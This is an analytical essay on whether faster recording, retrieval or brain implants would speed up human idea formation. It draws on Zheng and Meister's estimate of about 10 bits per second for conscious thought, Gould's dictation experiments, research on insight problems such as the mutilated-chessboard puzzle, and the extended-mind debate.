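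Haslanger points out a simpler explanation in *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*, a set of notes for an MIT philosophy course. The boy may have worked out the answer on the spot by reasoning from beliefs he already had. He did not know which line to use, but he could tell that sixteen and nine were wrong. Fine (2014) argues in *The Possibility of Inquiry* that Plato's own solution rests mainly on the difference between knowledge and mere true belief. A few true beliefs about a thing can guide a search for it, even if they are not knowledge.

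People can search the literature in the same way. Somebody stuck on the missing corners can find the proof by searching for "chessboard, dominoes, two corners removed", without having thought of the colours. A search needs a question, but the question can be far easier to form than the answer. This search works because others have described the puzzle in the same everyday words. A search fails if the lemma the mathematician needs belongs to another field and goes by a name she has never heard. A language model that accepts vague descriptions makes this failure less common.

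The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that scientists recognise good problems through tacit knowledge, which they have but can't put into words. The philosopher Michael Bradie replies in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* that the paradox, the puzzle of how anyone can search for what they don't yet know, can be dissolved without appealing to tacit knowledge. If Polanyi is right, a researcher can't type her best hunches into a search box. An implant that read hunches directly could then help, if anyone could decode them.

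The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon went further than Bradie. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, he argues that scientific discovery is ordinary problem solving and needs no theory of its own. On this view, forming an idea is a kind of search, and a machine could do it too. This weakens any argument that aids can never help to form ideas, although a search engine still cannot find an idea that nobody has written down.

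### Cheap retrieval may change which ideas people try

One objection to premise 2 builds on Licklider's remark that he often chose what to attempt based on whether the clerical work was feasible. A researcher who can check in ten seconds whether somebody has already tried an approach may consider dozens of approaches that she would once have dismissed as too much trouble. Faster retrieval then affects the quality of her ideas as well as the time she spends on them.

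The computer scientist John Gustafson made a related point about Amdahl's law in 1988. Amdahl's formula assumes that the amount of work stays fixed, but people with faster computers tend to take on larger problems. Suppose a researcher still spends 85 per cent of her day on preparation, but her tools for it are now 100 times faster. She does as much in that day as she once did in 85 days, whereas Amdahl's formula gave a speedup of only 6.3 times. This also bears on premise 5, because a time limit for one fixed task may be a poor measure of what she can achieve.

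However, nearly all the extra work is preparation. She still has the same 15 per cent of the day for everything else, so she forms more ideas only if the extra material makes them come more easily. A scientist who can test a hypothesis against a thousand datasets may see patterns that would not show up in ten, so Liang is probably too strict in accepting Gustafson's law for routine problems but not for exploring new ones. The better reply is that easy retrieval helps most when the missing piece is a known fact. Evidence on how often that happens should come from experiments with search tools and from the history of access to knowledge.

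### Aids that suggest ideas

Another LessWrong commenter imagined an implant that would compare whatever its owner was thinking about with all human knowledge, and point out analogies from books the owner had never read. The implant would let the mathematician find the lemma with the unfamiliar name without knowing what to ask for. It would also contradict premise 2, because suggesting that a problem about tiling resembles one about colouring is part of forming the idea.

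Bostrom's point about the whole-brain prosthesis suggests that if a machine can find deep analogies, the machine is doing the thinking, and the mathematician could just as well read its suggestions on a screen. Her success would be evidence for artificial intelligence and would have little bearing on faster recording or better memory. This is a fair objection to the implant, but the pair might still perform far better than the mathematician alone, and she may not care which of them had the idea.

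She would also have to judge the suggestions. If the machine offered 200 analogies a day and she spent five minutes on each, this would take her nearly 17 hours. Wang describes the same problem in chip design, where an agent can generate more variants than an engineer can inspect, and fewer changes are accepted as the number of candidates rises. A machine that could rank the analogies well would avoid this, but it would then be doing much of the checking too.

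### Writing as part of thinking

Premise 1 treats forming an idea and recording it as separate steps. Clark and Chalmers give reasons to doubt this in *The Extended Mind*. They describe a philosopher who thinks best by writing and develops her ideas as she goes. They also describe Scrabble players who shuffle their tiles to help themselves see words, and they regard the shuffling as part of thought.

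Their best measured example is the video game Tetris, where players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button. Turning it mentally takes about 1,000. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not just to put it in place. Pressing the button then replaces a step of their thinking and takes less than a third of the time.

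Clark and Chalmers then extend the claim from thinking to belief. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, 53rd Street, whereas Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did, because the notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for her. He always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds there.

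According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, however, supporters of "embedded cognition" agree that people rely heavily on tools but deny that the tools are literally parts of the mind. The bottleneck argument does not depend on who is right, because even if everything in the mathematician's notebooks counts as something she believes, she still has to combine those beliefs into a proof.

Part of Clark and Chalmers's argument supports Bostrom. They imagine Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory has a slow connection to the rest of her mind, and conclude that she still believes what she can retrieve. If a slow connection matters so little, and a notebook can already serve as memory, an implant with the same contents would be more convenient than the notebook but would not create a new kind of mind.

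The cases of the philosopher and the Scrabble player are harder to answer, because recording an idea is part of forming it. Suppose someone spends half their working time forming ideas and half on other tasks. A tool that makes the other tasks instant can speed up their work by at most a factor of 2. If two-fifths of the time spent forming ideas is the physical work of writing drafts, the tool can remove that too, and the limit rises to 3.3. But drafting may help partly because it is slow, which gives the writer time to notice what is wrong. Timed studies of writers can test how much of a pause is spent thinking.

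### When small delays break a train of thought

Premise 1 also assumes that a lookup delays the mathematician only by the time it takes. But a half-minute lookup lasts longer than working memory keeps an unrehearsed thought, so she can lose the one she was holding. Suppose she looks something up 20 times in an eight-hour day. The lookups take 10 minutes in total, and removing that delay would make her only 2 per cent faster. If she also needs five minutes each time to get back to where she was, she loses 110 minutes, and removing that delay would make her about 30 per cent faster.

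The loss could be larger for long arguments. If a line of thought needs ten lookups and each has a one in five chance of breaking it, she reaches the end only 11 per cent of the time. With instant lookup she might reach it nearly every time. Applying Amdahl's law only to the minutes spent on lookups would miss this ninefold improvement.

Licklider gives an extreme example of such a delay. A commander formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and waits until the following week for a calculation that takes 47 seconds. Nobody can think through a battle with delays like these. Even tsvibt concedes that very fast feedback might matter, because somebody who could adjust a computation by thought and watch the result change on the screen might think in ways that would otherwise take too much effort.

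Notes are the usual remedy for broken trains of thought. If the mathematician writes down each intermediate result, an interruption sends her back only one step, and most of the ninefold improvement disappears. She can also keep a search window open beside her work. An implant would have to improve on these habits, and it could not stop her from losing her train of thought while she is stuck.

A LessWrong commenter proposed an implant that would read a chess player's candidate move and return a computer's assessment within milliseconds. Its only advantage over typing the move into the computer would be saving a few seconds. Another commenter guessed that the implant would make very little difference in ordinary chess but would help somewhat in bullet chess, where each player has a minute or two for the whole game.

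## How fast people think and communicate, measured in bits per second

Elon Musk says people have a bandwidth problem. In a September 2026 interview, summarised in Chinese by 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), he put the peak human rate at about 100 bits per second, compared with trillions for computers. He said an AI talking to a person would be like a person talking to a tree. He had used the same comparison two years earlier, when Fortune (2024) reported his worry that AI would get bored waiting for people to communicate. His remedy is an implant with far more electrodes. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he said he expected "gigantic" improvements from it.

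In the same 2024 conversation, quoted in Muskwiki's *Human–AI symbiosis*, Musk estimated that a person averages less than one bit per second over a whole day. This is compatible with a much higher peak rate. Someone who communicates at 10 bits per second for 2.4 hours and is silent for the rest of the day averages one bit per second.

Musk mainly hopes that faster communication will keep people and AI aligned, a more modest goal than superintelligence. But his argument assumes that people produce thoughts faster than they can speak or type them. Zheng and Meister (2024) argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that the brain, not speech or typing, sets the limit.

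### Counting what a person could do next

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, converted published measurements, sports records and gaming statistics into bits per second. They ran no new experiments. The method dates from the 1950s. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes how Hick (1952) varied the number of choices in a simple reaction task and found that reaction time rose in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

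Suppose one of eight equally likely lamps lights up and a person has to press the matching key. A correct response carries three bits of information. People manage about five bits per second in such tasks, so the response takes about 0.6 seconds, and each doubling of the number of lamps adds about 0.2 seconds.

In most activities, some actions are likelier than others. The information in the next action is then its entropy:

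*H*(*A*) = −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability of action *i*. The entropy is zero if an observer can predict a person's next action with certainty, and 10 bits if there are 1,024 equally likely actions.

The trouble is that the answer depends on how finely the observer measures. Somebody scratching a toe performs one of a few movements if the observer measures in centimetres, and one of a huge number if the observer measures in microns. Zheng and Meister get round this by considering only tasks with a definite goal. If a typist presses a key for 91 milliseconds instead of 92, the text is the same, so they ignore the difference. They also ignore yawns. What remains is

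*I* = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*C*)

where *C* is the context, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far, and *H*(*A*|*C*) is the variation that the context doesn't explain. For example, a person who answers yes-or-no questions and gets one in ten wrong at random produces one bit of variation per answer, but 0.47 of it is noise, so each answer carries only 0.53 bits. For a performance without errors the second term is zero.

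### Typing and the Rubik's cube

An advanced typist copies a handwritten manuscript at 120 words per minute, or two words per second. With five characters to a word, this gives

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

The last factor is small because English is predictable. A letter chosen at random from 26 carries 4.7 bits, but *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives the usual information content of English as 1.0 to 1.5 bits per letter. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down drastically when copying random letters. At 1.5 bits per letter, the result would be 15 bits per second instead of 10. Most people type more slowly. The New York Times (2024) cites a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers who averaged 51 words per minute, which is about four bits per second at one bit per letter.

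In The Transmitter's interview *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister explains the result by saying that the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

Typing requires moving the fingers, so Zheng and Meister looked for a task that separates taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, the player inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. Tommy Cherry did this in 12.78 seconds in 2023, about 5.5 of which went on inspection. A cube has about 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible arrangements, or roughly 2<sup>65</sup>, so he took in 65 bits:

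65 bits / 5.5 s ≈ 11.8 bits/s

(The preprint gives the number of arrangements as 4.3 × 10<sup>16</sup>, but 65 bits is correct.) He spent the remaining 7.3 seconds putting on the blindfold and turning the cube, a rate of 8.9 bits per second. If his hands had limited his speed, he should have inspected the cube far faster than he solved it.

Zheng and Meister's other figures vary more than the headline number suggests.

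| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | About 5 |
| Memory contests with binary digits or playing cards | 5 to 18 |
| Tetris at the highest level | About 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| StarCraft, a fast strategy game, at professional level | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between small targets | 10 to 12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to spoken English | 13 |
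| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising objects in drawings | 30 to 50 |
| Speaking, average of 17 languages | 39 |

*Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, a newer test of computer pointing, found that people using a mouse reached about 5 to 6 bits per second, near the bottom of this range.

Some of the spread comes from how researchers count bits. The table lists speaking at 39 bits per second and listening at 13, but people surely don't take in conversation at a third of the speed they produce it. The listening figure uses a recommended narration speed of 160 words per minute and one bit per character. The speaking figure comes from a separate study and, as Zheng and Meister acknowledge, still counts much of the redundancy in language. The figure for drawings depends on the guess that viewers choose each name from about 1,000 familiar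 nouns, so each name counts as 10 bits. Most people named two objects after seeing a set of 16 for half a second, which gives 20 bits in 0.5 seconds.

The figure for reading is three to four times higher than the figure for typing, though both assume one bit per character. "10 bits per second" is a fair round number for skilled action, but Zheng and Meister's own table contradicts their claim that people never extract more than about 10 bits per second from what they see. They regard many of their estimates as reliable only to within a factor of two. This hardly matters for their main point, because they are comparing these rates with one that is about a hundred million times higher.

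### A billion bits in, ten bits out

The voltage of a cone, one of the eye's colour-sensitive cells, varies over about 100 millivolts with about 1 millivolt of noise, so it can take roughly 100 distinguishable values. It changes up to about 20 times per second. Zheng and Meister calculate from these numbers that each cone has a capacity of 270 bits per second, which gives about 1.6 billion bits per second for the 6 million cones in one eye.

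That is the most the cones could transmit under ideal conditions, and much of it never leaves the eye. The same paper estimates that the optic nerve carries at most 100 million bits per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an older estimate of the retina's output, about 10 million bits per second, which is in line with Bostrom's figure. Even this lower estimate is a million times the typist's rate.

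The gap supports Bostrom's objection to implants that feed in more data, but its implications for implants that read data out are less clear. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle compares the problem to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read a number plate even though the plate contains only a few characters. An implant might similarly need thousands of electrodes to recover a message of 10 bits per second. Angle works for Paradromics, which makes such implants, but the point is good.

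The low rate also limits how much a person can remember. A person who took in 10 bits every second for a hundred years, without sleeping, would acquire about 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated a lower rate of learning, about two bits per second, as reported in *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (2011). Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the brain's synapses at up to 50 terabytes. They call this a vast overestimate, but people are still unlikely to forget things because they have run out of room. An implant that only added storage would therefore probably not improve memory, but one that made retrieval more reliable might.

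### Would a telephone do as well?

Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain, once connected to a computer, would communicate with it at about 10 bits per second, so he could instead use a telephone, which engineers designed to carry speech. The researchers call the feeling that we have much more in our minds than we can express "the Musk illusion". A person could do any one of about 1,000 things in the next second, which makes it feel as though they could do them all at once. In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the research, says that nature seems to have built a speed limit into conscious thought and that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it".

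The two sides largely agree on how fast people communicate. Musk's peak of 100 bits per second is only about twice the highest figure in the table. They disagree about what limits the speed. Musk says the fingers are what slow people down, but talking is only about a third faster than typing, and Cherry took in the cube not much faster than he could turn it.

Musk's concern about AI is stronger when applied to information flowing from machines to people. An AI system may write a million-character report in minutes, but a person would need six to ten hours to read it at the speeds in the table. This is a bandwidth problem for anyone who has to supervise a machine. People can skim at about 60 characters per second, but they understand less. An implant would help only if the eyes were the slow part, and the loss of comprehension suggests that they are not.

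### Movement that nobody thinks about

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objects that the figure leaves out the unconscious signals that let people stand, walk or recover from a trip. With those included, he told The New York Times, "you're going to end up with a vastly higher bit rate". According to Xie and Alanwar's summary of a later comment, Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argued that unconscious control of movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of a person's throughput.

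Angle offers a number. Take 14 groups of joints, allow each of them only 10 positions, and update them 10 times per second. Since log<sub>2</sub> 10 is about 3.32, describing the body's posture takes

14 × 3.32 bits × 10 per second ≈ 465 bits/s

Angle's calculation overestimates the information rate of movement because it treats every position as equally likely at every moment. A person's knee will be almost exactly where it was a tenth of a second ago, so counting every posture is like counting 4.7 bits for every letter of English. The rate for movement may still be well above 10 bits per second, but this calculation does not show that.

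In *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, published in Neith, Meister replies that faster unconscious processing is possible in principle but that he knows of no proven case. The paper discusses kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly rewired itself to match. The kittens learned only about two bits, because the range of orientations they expected narrowed from 180 degrees to about 40, and log<sub>2</sub>(180/40) is about two.

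Sauerbrei is probably right about movement, but that doesn't undermine the argument about implants, because the mathematician's implant is supposed to transmit ideas, and signals about keeping her balance would add nothing to a proof. Sauerbrei called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

### A faster stream inside?

A fast stream of thought that never shows in behavior is harder to rule out. Every rate in the table is based on something a person did. This is true even of the rate for inspecting the cube, because the only evidence of what Cherry took in is that he then solved it. As Jiang points out, such measurements are compatible with a faster inner flow of plans and meanings.

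Zheng and Meister's only example that involves no movement is the game of Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of a thing and the other tries to identify it with 20 yes-or-no questions. If the guesser usually wins, they reason, the thinker has picked one of about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) things within a few seconds, which comes to 10 bits per second or less. This is weak evidence because the estimate counts only the different things people end up choosing, not those they considered and rejected first. It also measures how fast people retrieve something they already know, whereas Musk's critics are mostly concerned with new ideas.

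The measure surely misses some inner activity. Jiang notes that a word can become active in the brain's language system while it is only one of several candidates, and the speaker may never say it. An implant could perhaps pick up all the candidates, but sending five half-formed versions of a sentence would not make the user think five times faster, because the user would still have to choose one. Musk would be right only if the hidden stream consisted of finished thoughts. The psychology of chess counts against this, at least for deliberate planning. Zheng and Meister point out that even grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, although a player who could follow many lines at once would have a great advantage.

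Xie and Alanwar later called the number itself contested and listed other estimates for conscious processing of about 40 and 52 bits per second. They concluded that the whole conscious stream amounts to at most a few tens of bits. If the limit is really 50, and an implant let the mathematician write at that rate instead of at 10, an hour of typing would take 12 minutes. That is a speedup by a factor of five, while Musk's comparison with computers involves a factor of billions.

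### A conjecture that takes ten seconds to type

Suppose the mathematician works for two years and then states a new conjecture in 100 characters. At one bit per character, it contains about 100 bits, and a fast typist can enter it in ten seconds. If she worked 2,000 hours a year, she spent 14.4 million seconds on the problem, so her output averaged about 0.000007 bits per second, less than a millionth of her typing rate. An implant that transmitted the sentence instantly would have saved her ten seconds.

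If 10 bits per second were the only limit on her thinking, she would have had the conjecture in ten seconds. It took two years, so the delay had some cause other than the limit Zheng and Meister measured. They show that a wider channel would probably not help much. But the output rate doesn't measure how hard an idea is to form, because it would be the same for a trivial sentence of equal length.

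Bits measure how long it takes to specify a message once somebody has thought of it. Each additional bit adds only a tenth of a second to the typing but doubles the number of candidates in a blind search. The idea that solves the domino puzzle is even shorter. "Count the colours" is 17 characters and takes less than two seconds to type, but many people never think of it.

Better thinking can produce fewer bits per second. A chess player choosing among 30 legal moves produces at most 4.9 bits. A beginner who moves after five seconds therefore produces about one bit per second, while a grandmaster who studies the same position for ten minutes and finds a winning sacrifice produces about 0.008. Angle jokes that Hamlet spends a whole soliloquy on a single binary choice, which is at most one bit.

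The typist in Zheng and Meister's calculation is copying a manuscript that somebody else wrote, so ten bits per second is a speed for recording existing words. If people are much slower when they have to compose the text themselves, their typing speed doesn't limit how fast they write.

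## Experiments that time people as they write and solve problems

If hand speed limits how fast people write, a faster way of recording words should save as much time when they compose a text as when they copy one. The psychologist John Gould tested this at IBM in the late 1970s and early 1980s. He timed people as they wrote letters by hand, dictated them for a typist, or recorded spoken messages for the recipient.

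### Letters by hand and by voice

Gould and Boies (1978) found in *How Authors Think about Their Writing, Dictating, and Speaking* that adults with a few hours' practice dictated one-page letters about as fast as they wrote them by hand. Outside raters thought the dictated and handwritten letters were equally good. Judging by the fastest rates at which people can talk and write, dictation could be 500 per cent faster than handwriting.

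In *How Experts Dictate* (1978), Gould gave the same tasks to eight business executives who had dictated for years. They dictated 20 to 65 per cent faster than they wrote, partly because they wrote a little more slowly than the novices. They dictated routine letters about 20 per cent faster than the novices did, but were no faster on complex letters, which required more thought.

Gould and Boies found in *Writing, Dictating, and Speaking Letters* (1978) that planning took about two-thirds of the time whether people wrote, dictated or spoke their letters. Suppose a handwritten letter takes 12 minutes, 8 for planning and 4 for getting the words down. If planning still took 8 minutes, then by Amdahl's law even getting the words down instantly would make the whole job only 50 per cent faster.

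This roughly fits the executives, although their best result, 65 per cent, is above the limit. But planning can't take a fixed number of minutes if it takes two-thirds of the time by every method. Gould also filmed people composing letters on the clumsy text editors of the day. These letters took 50 per cent longer than handwritten ones, and planning again took two-thirds of the time. The 12-minute letter would take 18 minutes, with 12 of planning instead of 8. The letter was presumably no harder to think of on a computer, so either people used the delays to think more, or the tool caused some of what Gould counted as planning. Some of the thinking time therefore depends on how people record their words, which the simple version of the bottleneck argument doesn't allow for.

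Speaking a message for the recipient to hear saved more time than dictating. It took between 35 and 75 per cent as long as writing, and raters thought the results about equally effective. People talk equally fast in both cases, so speaking speed can't explain the extra saving. People may plan a letter more carefully than its purpose requires when they expect someone to read it.

Speaking slowly also handicapped people less than one might expect. Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz simulated a typewriter that takes dictation, and in some versions people had to pause between words or keep to a vocabulary of 1,000 words. They concluded that some versions could be at least as good as handwriting or ordinary dictation, even for first-time users, and that speaking in isolated words might be good enough if the vocabulary was large. If people had already composed whole letters in their heads, having to dictate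 them one word at a time should have been very frustrating.

### Twelve seconds of thought

Early speech recognition was slower than typing because people had to correct its mistakes. *Speech Error Correction* (Larson and Mowatt, 2003) reports a 1999 experiment in which Karat and colleagues at IBM had people copy text. Participants produced 32.5 correct words per minute by keyboard and 13.6 by voice. Those who practised with the speech software for weeks reached 25.1. Human Factors International's *Cool stuff and UX resources* describes another IBM experiment from that year, in which users spoke at about 105 words per minute before corrections. The raw speed of an input method can therefore be several times the rate at which people produce usable text with it.

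By 2020, speech recognition was good enough for a fairer test. *Comparing Smartphone Speech Recognition and Touchscreen Typing for Composition and Transcription* (Foley, Casiez and Vogel, 2020) tested 28 people as they composed and copied sentences on a phone, both by typing and by speaking. They first saw sets of three pictures, such as a boy, a boat and a cat, and composed a sentence connecting each set. One participant wrote "The boy's cat was afraid of going in a boat." On a later day, the same people copied sentences of similar length, half of which were their own.

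| Average time per sentence, in seconds | Typing | Speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 16.9 | 9.3 |
| Composing | 29.2 | 20.8 |
| Extra time for composing | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| of which before the first word | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| of which after the first word | 8.1 | 2.4 |

Once people had started, they entered words more than three times as fast by voice as by typing, whether they were copying or composing. Speaking cut the total time by 45 per cent for copying but by only 29 per cent for composing. Composing took about 12 seconds longer than copying by either method, which is a rough measure of how long people took to think of the sentence. Speakers did most of this thinking before they began, while typists did about two-thirds of it as they typed.

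The result supports the view that a faster channel does not speed up thinking, but it also shows that forming an idea isn't always the slow step. Typing an easy sentence on a phone took about 17 seconds, longer than thinking of it. An implant that recorded the sentence instantly would have cut the total from 29 seconds to about 12, making the whole task 2.4 times faster.

Although speaking was faster, users were divided over whether they preferred it for composing. Of the 28 users, 27 preferred speaking when they copied text, but only 12 preferred it when they composed, while 14 preferred typing. Some said that speaking forced them to work out the whole sentence beforehand, and several felt more creative when typing. Embarrassment about talking to a phone also played a part.

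### What a pause means

Researchers can also study this question by recording every keystroke or pen stroke and measuring the gaps between them. Pauses can account for up to half the time people spend composing a text, according to *In a split second*, an article about handwriting in typical and struggling writers.

A child may pause to think about what to say, or because she can't remember how to spell a word or form a letter. Children's pauses become fewer and shorter as their handwriting becomes more fluent, so some of them must come from the work of writing the words down. Pauses can also understate how much people think. The people typing on phones did much of their thinking after they had begun to type, and some of it may have happened while their thumbs were moving.

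Keystroke logs record behaviour, so researchers still have to infer what the writer was thinking. *A Bayesian hierarchical mixture model for extracting process features*, a recent example of such work, describes writing as a system in which generating ideas, phrasing them, rereading and revising all affect one another. *Exploitation and exploration in text evolution* also stresses that planning, phrasing and revising interrupt one another. The share of time spent forming ideas therefore depends partly on how researchers define that activity. Gould's two-thirds and the keystroke researchers' half are compatible because they measure different things.

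### A pencil tied to a brick

Douglas Engelbart, the engineer best known for developing the computer mouse, instead made writing slower by having people write with a pencil tied to a brick. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he called this a way to "de-augment" the individual. According to dgsiegel, in *getting rid of the brick*, people found it hard to write even a single word, and some had to make their letters larger.

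Engelbart wanted to build computer tools for "improving the intellectual effectiveness of the individual human being" (quoted in Roach, 2024, *Writing Bricks*). His experiment with a pencil tied to a brick showed that tools affect what people can do. This might seem to support the case for implants. If removing the brick makes such a difference, replacing a keyboard with a brain-computer interface could make another.

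One reason to doubt this is that recording took only 4 of the 12 minutes spent on the letter. A tool that made recording ten times slower would quadruple the total to 48 minutes, while one that made it ten times faster would cut the total by only 30%, to 8.4 minutes. The brick test therefore shows how much a bad tool can slow writing, but it is weak evidence of how much a tool better than a pencil could speed it up.

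Recording ideas slowly can also make them worse. Engelbart argued that people can understand or invent only in small steps, and that they solve complex problems by using tools and methods that break the problems into such steps. Someone who needs a minute to write down each step will probably write down fewer and have to keep the rest in working memory.

Children provide the best evidence of this because many still find handwriting hard. Reece and Cumming, in *Evaluating Speech-Based Composition Methods*, point out that writers have to attend to spelling, punctuation and hand movements as well as their overall plan. Dictation removes some of those demands but leaves the writer with no text to look back at. Reece and Cumming also tested a "listening word processor".

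A meta-analysis by Goldberg, Russell and Cook found that schoolchildren wrote more and better on computers than with pencil and paper. *The dynamics of narrative writing in primary grade children*, a keystroke study from Norway, discusses this result and adds that computers make it easier to reread, erase and move text. Children who used computers revised more, so the improvement may come as much from easier revision as from speed.

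These benefits probably shrink once recording words becomes automatic. A child who stops worrying about how to form a *g* can think about the story instead, but an adult who types without looking already spends little attention on typing and so has little to free up. Gould's executives, who could dictate without effort, were no faster than novices on complex letters.

### More ideas, breaks and better questions

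Writing a letter or a single sentence takes some thought, but hardly anyone gets stuck on it. Psychologists study more original thinking with tasks such as listing unusual uses for a brick. Since the 1950s, they have found that people's ideas tend to become more original as the session goes on, but come more slowly. People begin with uses they remember, such as building a wall or holding a door open, and think of stranger ones later.

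Recording matters very little here, because writing "doorstop" takes a second or two. A faster brain might help a good deal, since it would get through the obvious uses sooner and reach the original ones within the same session. But the psychologists Roger Beaty and Paul Silvia found in 2012 that originality rose less over the session among people who scored higher on reasoning tests, because their early ideas were already fairly good. This looks like the trade-off between making more attempts and choosing them better.

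Taking a break from a problem sometimes helps people solve it, which psychologists call incubation. Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod combined 117 studies of incubation in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (2009). In a typical experiment, some participants work on a problem continuously, while others take a break partway through. Breaks improved performance by about 0.32 standard deviations on average. This means a randomly chosen person who took a break would do better than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if breaks had no effect. For tasks that require many different ideas, the effect was 0.65 standard deviations, or about 68 per cent. Breaks also helped more when people had worked on the problem for longer beforehand.

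Researchers still dispute why breaks help people solve problems, and the implications for enhancement depend on the explanation. If the brain keeps working on the problem unconsciously, a faster brain would finish that work sooner. If people benefit from a chance hint in their surroundings, a faster brain would still have to wait for the hint. If breaks help people forget an approach that was misleading them, perfect recall might do harm, because they would still remember that approach when they returned to the problem.

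In all these tasks, the experimenter supplies the question. In a study published in the 1970s, Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi examined how artists find their own. They asked art students to choose from a collection of objects, arrange them and draw the result. Some students settled on an arrangement quickly and spent most of the session drawing it. Others handled more objects, looked at them more closely and kept changing the composition after they had started to draw. Judges tended to rate the second group's drawings as more original, and those students were more likely to be successful artists years later.

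The study suggests that taking time to find a question helps, and that drawing faster would not have replaced it. However, the students chose how much to explore, and the more talented ones may have been more curious about the objects. Telling a hasty student to handle more objects therefore might not improve the drawing.

### How people solve the missing-corners puzzle

The chessboard puzzle makes it unusually easy to distinguish searching from having the right idea. The philosopher Max Black published it in 1946, and *In Search of Insight* (1990), by Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon, used it to study how people get unstuck.

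Most people begin by trying to cover the board, which has 108 places to put a domino once the two corners are removed. At most 30 dominoes fit, and the two squares left over always have the same colour, so no domino can cover both. Solvers see this as a near miss, so they move a few dominoes and try again.

Kaplan and Simon varied how easy it was to notice this. Some participants had a blank grid, and others had an ordinary coloured board. Other boards had a word on each square, either "black" or "pink" in one version and "bread" or "butter" in another. The puzzle and the number of possible arrangements were the same each time. People with the blank grid took longest and needed the most hints, while those with "bread" and "butter" did best, because those words made them think of pairs. Once they saw that each domino had to cover one square of each kind, the rest of the proof followed quickly.

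This is good evidence that solvers can be slow because they are searching in the wrong place. Every participant given the blank grid was fast enough to count 32 and 30. But speed could still help. Kaplan and Simon thought that people often found the answer by noticing what stayed the same in every failed attempt, such as the colour of the leftover squares. A solver who looked at the leftovers and made the failed attempts ten times faster might notice the pattern ten times sooner.

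The puzzle has also been hard for computers. In 1964 the AI researcher John McCarthy proposed it as a hard test for programs that prove theorems. When a program applies resolution, a standard method, to McCarthy's own statement of the problem, the number of steps it needs grows exponentially with the size of the board. Short proofs exist if the program may introduce new variables, which let it describe the board in a more useful way.

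Beskin and Dietrich object that Kaplan and Simon's theory is unfalsifiable. The theory attributes insight to choosing a good representation, or way of describing the problem to oneself. One can always explain a sudden success by saying that the person found a good representation, and a failure by saying that they didn't. This is a fair objection to explaining a solution after the event. It applies less to the experiment, because Kaplan and Simon chose the labels in advance and could have found that the labels made no difference.

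*Testing Two Cognitive Theories of Insight* compares two explanations of how people solve insight problems. One is that they have to change how they represent the problem, and the other is that they switch approach when they see that they are making too little progress. Its eye-tracking experiments gave some support to both, but changes of representation predicted performance better. Batchelder and Alexander write in *Insight Problem Solving* (2012) that a typical insight problem allows several representations, each with its own search space. The solver may therefore also have to search among representations, and the size of that search is hard to estimate.

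Knowledge makes the right representation of a problem easier to find. In *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019), Bilalić, Graf and colleagues gave the chessboard puzzle to chess experts, who solved it better than other people but felt less of an "Aha!" Chess players have spent years noticing the colours of squares, so the crucial fact comes to mind easily. This supports the case for memory that supplies relevant facts without a deliberate search. But familiar knowledge can also mislead people, which is partly why insight problems are hard.

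People may still have a lot of searching to do after they find the right idea. A puzzle by the psychologist George Katona starts with 16 matches that form five equal squares, and the solver has to move three matches to leave four. The key idea is that four separate squares need exactly 16 matches, so no two squares can share a side. The solver still has to choose which three matches to move, out of 560 possible sets, and where to put them. In experiments with 168 people, *Insight and Search in Katona’s Five-Square Problem* reports that search could remain a major obstacle after people had changed how they represented the problem. A faster mind would have an advantage on problems like this.

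### From an hour in the laboratory to two years of work

The share of time that goes on recording seems to fall as the thinking gets harder.

| Task | Share of time spent recording |
|---|---|
| A sentence about three pictures, typed on a phone | About 58% |
| A one-page letter | At most about a third |
| A proof that takes two years | About 1% |

The last figure is an estimate. A paper of 50,000 characters has about 10,000 words, and copying it at the 32.5 words per minute of Karat's typists would take a little over five hours. If the mathematician typed the whole paper ten times, she would spend 51 of the 4,000 hours typing. The estimate leaves out the notes and sketches she makes while thinking. These could take far longer, but she may need to make many of them slowly for them to help.

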